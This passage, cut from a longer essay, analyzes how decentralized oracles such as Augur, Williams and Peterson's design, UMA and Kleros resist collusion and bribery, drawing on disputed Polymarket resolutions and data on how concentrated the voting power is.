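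This protects Beatrix completely, as long as the bet is in a token that can split. Pounds and ether don't split when an oracle does. A contract that holds them has to pay one person, so it must pick a branch, and an attacker can try to influence that choice. Buterin accepts that each subjective system would need its own currency, which could mean thousands of currencies.

### Augur's fork

Peterson and colleagues built a limited version of the split into the 2018 design for Augur. In each round, holders who dispute the outcome need a bond of

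B = 2A − 3S,

where A is all the REP staked on the question so far and S is the part already staked on the outcome they prefer. Suppose the designated reporter stakes 10 REP on the false answer, "remain". An honest holder can switch the result to "leave" with 20 REP. An attacker can switch it back with 30, the next switch takes 60, and after that the bond doubles each time. Whichever side is ahead holds two thirds of the stake, so if the result stands, it gains 50% from the losers.

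When a bond exceeds 2.5% of all REP, Augur forks. With a million REP, this would happen at the twelfth dispute, after about three months of weekly rounds. The contract then creates a new "universe" for each possible answer, including "invalid", and gives holders up to 60 days to move their REP into one of them. They can't move it back. Holders who move their REP in time get 5% extra. The fork also delays all other unsettled markets.

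The universe that receives the most REP settles the disputed question and takes over the waiting markets. So an attacker who moves more REP than the honest holders do still wins the bets, and could also settle every other open market falsely. The honest holders keep their REP in the true universe, where they can start again with new customers.

Let P be the price of REP, P_f its price in the false universe, M the number of tokens and S the share that honest holders move to the true universe. The attacker has to move slightly more than SM tokens, so the attack costs (P − P_f)SM. If I is the money in Augur's open markets and I_p the money in bets elsewhere that copy its answers, the fork is safe when

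I + I_p < (P − P_f)SM,

or when S is above one half, since the attacker then can't find enough tokens.

Peterson and colleagues assume that REP in a false universe is worthless, that at least 20% of REP moves to the true one, and that bets elsewhere that rely on Augur's results total at most half of the bets on Augur itself. Under these assumptions, all REP together must be worth at least 7.5 times the money in Augur's open markets to make an attack unprofitable, or 15 times if only 10% moves to the true universe. When turnout is low, a cartel can win without a majority of all REP. For example, 21% is enough if 20% moves to the true universe and the other 59% does not move.

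Augur tries to keep REP valuable by raising its fees, by at most a third each week, when REP's total value falls below the target. Bets on a big sporting event can grow much faster than that. The assumption that REP in the false universe is worthless also seems safer for a referendum than for a badly worded question, because both universes might keep some customers after a dispute over wording.

### Customers who drop the liars

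Williams and Peterson wanted an oracle that would survive even if the voters could make binding agreements, since contracts make such agreements easy. In their design, the owners of a pool of tokens report the answers. The customer pays a fee to every token in the pool before the vote, and the answer with the most tokens wins. The next customer then checks the previous answer and removes from the pool every token that didn't vote for the truth, so those tokens earn no more fees.

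Suppose the pool is worth £1 million and owners of 51% of it vote that Britain remained. The oracle announces the false answer and Arthur collects. But the next customer pays only the honest 49%, and the liars lose up to £510,000. Under a shared reward, the honest voters would have lost their deposits. Here they lose nothing, so a voter who expects everybody else to lie still does best by telling the truth.

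The design also defeats the p+ε bribe, because winning the vote doesn't protect liars from losses. A briber would have to compensate them for their tokens even if the attack succeeded, so a successful attack would no longer be free.

A cartel with enough votes to win loses more than it gains if the total gain from a false answer, including every outside bet, is less than half the value of the pool. However the cartel divides the money, at least one member then ends up worse off than if she had been honest, so she won't sign the agreement.

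A new customer of this basic version has to check every earlier vote. Two later versions let the customer propose an answer, which stands unless somebody disputes it with a bond. A cartel could then try to pay everybody not to dispute a false proposal. If 200 holders could each earn £500 by disputing it, the cartel would have to pay them £100,000 in total, so these versions also need many holders who can afford the bond.

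Williams and Peterson point out a weakness in the customers' incentives. In any one round, a customer gains nothing by dropping the liars and loses nothing by dropping the honest voters instead. Customers have a reason to drop the liars only because they will need the oracle again. Williams and Peterson leave open whether a better design could make the honest choice strictly profitable.

In the reviews of *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, which the journal *Ledger* published with the replies, Reviewer B objected that one group might control most of the voters and most of the customers, and would be unlikely to punish itself. Williams and Peterson, who wrote the paper, replied that their proof covers such a group because it is just a coalition of voters and customers. But in their model the profit from a lie comes from the customer, so the group would be taking its own money. A betting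 site that colluded with the voters would instead be taking money from its bettors.

The reviewer also asked about profits outside the oracle and compared the problem to sports betting on minor leagues, where the bets can be worth more than the match. Williams and Peterson conceded the point. Customers can punish a liar by no more than the value of her tokens, but her possible gain has no limit.

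### The mineral-deal vote

UMA has decided more disputes over real money than any of the designs above. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, describes the usual procedure. Somebody proposes a result for a Polymarket question and stakes $750 on it. If nobody objects, the result stands. Otherwise, UMA's token holders may vote on it. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), UMA's designers intended that buying a supermajority of the tokens should cost more than any false result could earn.

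Most proposals are never disputed. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 ended in a verdict of "too early", meaning that somebody had proposed a result before the rules allowed one. Most disputes therefore seem to result from haste rather than attempted theft.

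The best-known failure also began with an early proposal. In March 2025, people traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. No agreement existed, but somebody proposed "yes", somebody else objected, and UMA's voters chose "yes". The market's odds of a deal rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. Schuh attributes the result to one actor with about 25% of the voting power.

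Bettors accused a large holder of manipulating the vote. Supporters of UMA denied that it was an attack on the oracle. Polymarket admitted that the market had closed too soon and, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, against its users' expectations. But it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused refunds.

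It isn't clear that anyone lied for money. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that any participant made a large profit. The holder may have misread the rules or wanted to avoid being on the losing side.

A holder with 25% of the votes shouldn't be able to win alone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, indicates that 65% of the votes is enough to pass a result. If that threshold applied in March 2025, the holder also needed about 53% of everybody else's votes. Some of those voters presumably agreed with him, but the survey also suggests that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth when a large holder has visibly backed the wrong answer, and it cites a Polymarket vote as an example. In 2014, Buterin left open how much influence a holder with between 1% and 49% would have, and this vote suggests that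 it can be a good deal more than the holder's share.

Sealed ballots don't remove that influence, because a holder can say how he will vote. Barron's (2026) reports that on 29 March 2026 the odds that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had spoken rose as high as 96.5% without any news. The apparent cause was that a UMA voter with about 10% of the votes had announced a "yes" on the chat service Discord. Two UMA voters held positions in that market.

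After the mineral-deal vote, Agrawal (2025) reported in *Polymarket and UMA to Strengthen Monitoring Systems After ‘Ukraine Rare Earth’ Incident* that the two organisations would build better monitoring, and Polymarket promised clearer rules. Nechepurenko's data and sources show two changes. A newer version of UMA's oracle contract can restrict who may propose a result, which should reduce early proposals. Market creators also issue official clarifications, of which Nechepurenko counted 1,549. Neither change limits how many votes one person can cast.

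The aftermath also bears on whether a lie destroys a token's value. Polymarket kept using UMA, and according to Barron's, UMA held 354 Polymarket votes in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. The number of votes doesn't show what happened to the token's price. Still, UMA's main customer stayed after a result that it admitted was premature, whereas Augur assumes that customers leave an oracle after it reports a lie.

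### Questions without a clear answer

In 2025 another Polymarket question asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he wore a black jacket and trousers to a NATO summit. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, and people who had bet on "yes" expected to be paid, but UMA's voters decided on "no". Schuh describes this as oracle manipulation. Liu and colleagues give it as an example of an ambiguous question, which fits better with what we know. Honest voters could disagree about the same photographs, so the result alone can't show whether anybody colluded.

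A 2026 dispute was also over a single word. The company Strategy sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale only afterwards. According to The Defiant, about $60 million depended on whether "selling in May" required announcing the sale in May as well. Polymarket resolved the market as "no", and in July two traders sued it for breach of contract, as The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports.

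Ambiguity weakens every restraint on a majority, because customers can't punish a lie unless they recognize it. It also lets voters who have bet on the outcome give an honest-looking reason for choosing the answer that pays them. One person told DL News that the way to sway a dispute is to push an argument just as UMA holders vote, so that replies come too late.

### Who holds the votes

Several groups of journalists and researchers have measured how concentrated UMA's votes are.

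- The five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in late 2025 and the largest thirteen more than 65%, according to *SoK*.
- Outlook Money reports that just nine wallets cast about half of all the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years.
- A Wall Street Journal analysis, summarised in Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes.

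The Journal's analysis also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. This doesn't prove that any of them voted dishonestly, but it means we can't assume that the voters and the bettors are different people. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) reports more than 1,150 disputed bets in the first months of 2026, so there are many opportunities for dishonest voting.

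Thirteen wallets may belong to fewer than thirteen people. Even if they don't, a cartel of thirteen is very different from the 51 strangers in the earlier examples, because its members can talk on Discord, vote together on hundreds of questions a year, and can see afterwards how each wallet voted. A double agent among them could still block a false result, since the thirteen have little more than 65% between them, but she would then face the same twelve people in the next dispute.

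None of these cases tests Sztorc's argument directly. The mineral-deal vote involved one large holder and perhaps some followers, and nobody has shown that he recruited anyone. If a holder can win because others guess how he will vote and follow him, he doesn't need their promises, so a double agent has no promise to break. The cases also don't show that the double-agent incentive fails, since a cartel that collapsed for that reason would leave no trace in the results.

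Low turnout makes the concentration of voting power worse. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a small group of UMA holders could decide outcomes if few others take part.

Kleros also limits large holders by drawing its jurors at random. The best evidence of how many people stake there is still the 49 addresses in its doge pilot, and according to Schuh it has handled more than 1,000 disputes since 2019. The figures below compare the chances of getting most of the jury seats for someone with 25% of the stake and someone with 60%.

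| Jurors on the panel | Holder with 25% | Holder with 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 65% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 87% |

The actor who apparently swung a UMA decision with 25% of the votes would have had almost no chance of controlling a final panel of 31 jurors. But appeals help someone who holds 60% of the stake, because larger panels match the distribution of stake more closely. Kleros's last defence against such a holder is to fork its token, as Augur does. Schuh's court for Solana has no fork. Instead, each group of jurors can stake a different token, which limits the damage from capturing one, and Schuh tells applications not to bring disputes worth more than the cheapest attack would cost.

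### A judge above the voters

Liu and colleagues propose having the contract enforce that advice. Before a vote, the contract would estimate how much a false result could earn and let the vote go ahead only if controlling the result would take at least that much stake. If all $60 million in the Strategy dispute was at risk and a simple majority decided, voters would have to commit $120 million.

Anybody who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond and take the question to a trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the contract takes the liars' stake and uses it to compensate the bettors. The stake stays locked for some time after the result so that the liars can't withdraw it first. Using records from Polymarket and UMA and their middle estimate of the cost of checking an answer, Liu and colleagues calculate that voters would need rewards of no more than about $120 in 99% of the markets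 the system accepts.

The penalty now rises with the profit from lying, a link that the token's price doesn't guarantee. The penalty still can't cover bets that the contract can't detect, and Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous questions because such questions have no correct answer, so there are no wrong answers to penalize. If the voters together don't have enough stake, the question goes straight to the reviewer. The largest bets would therefore depend on one trusted party, as Arthur and Beatrix's bet depended on Charles.
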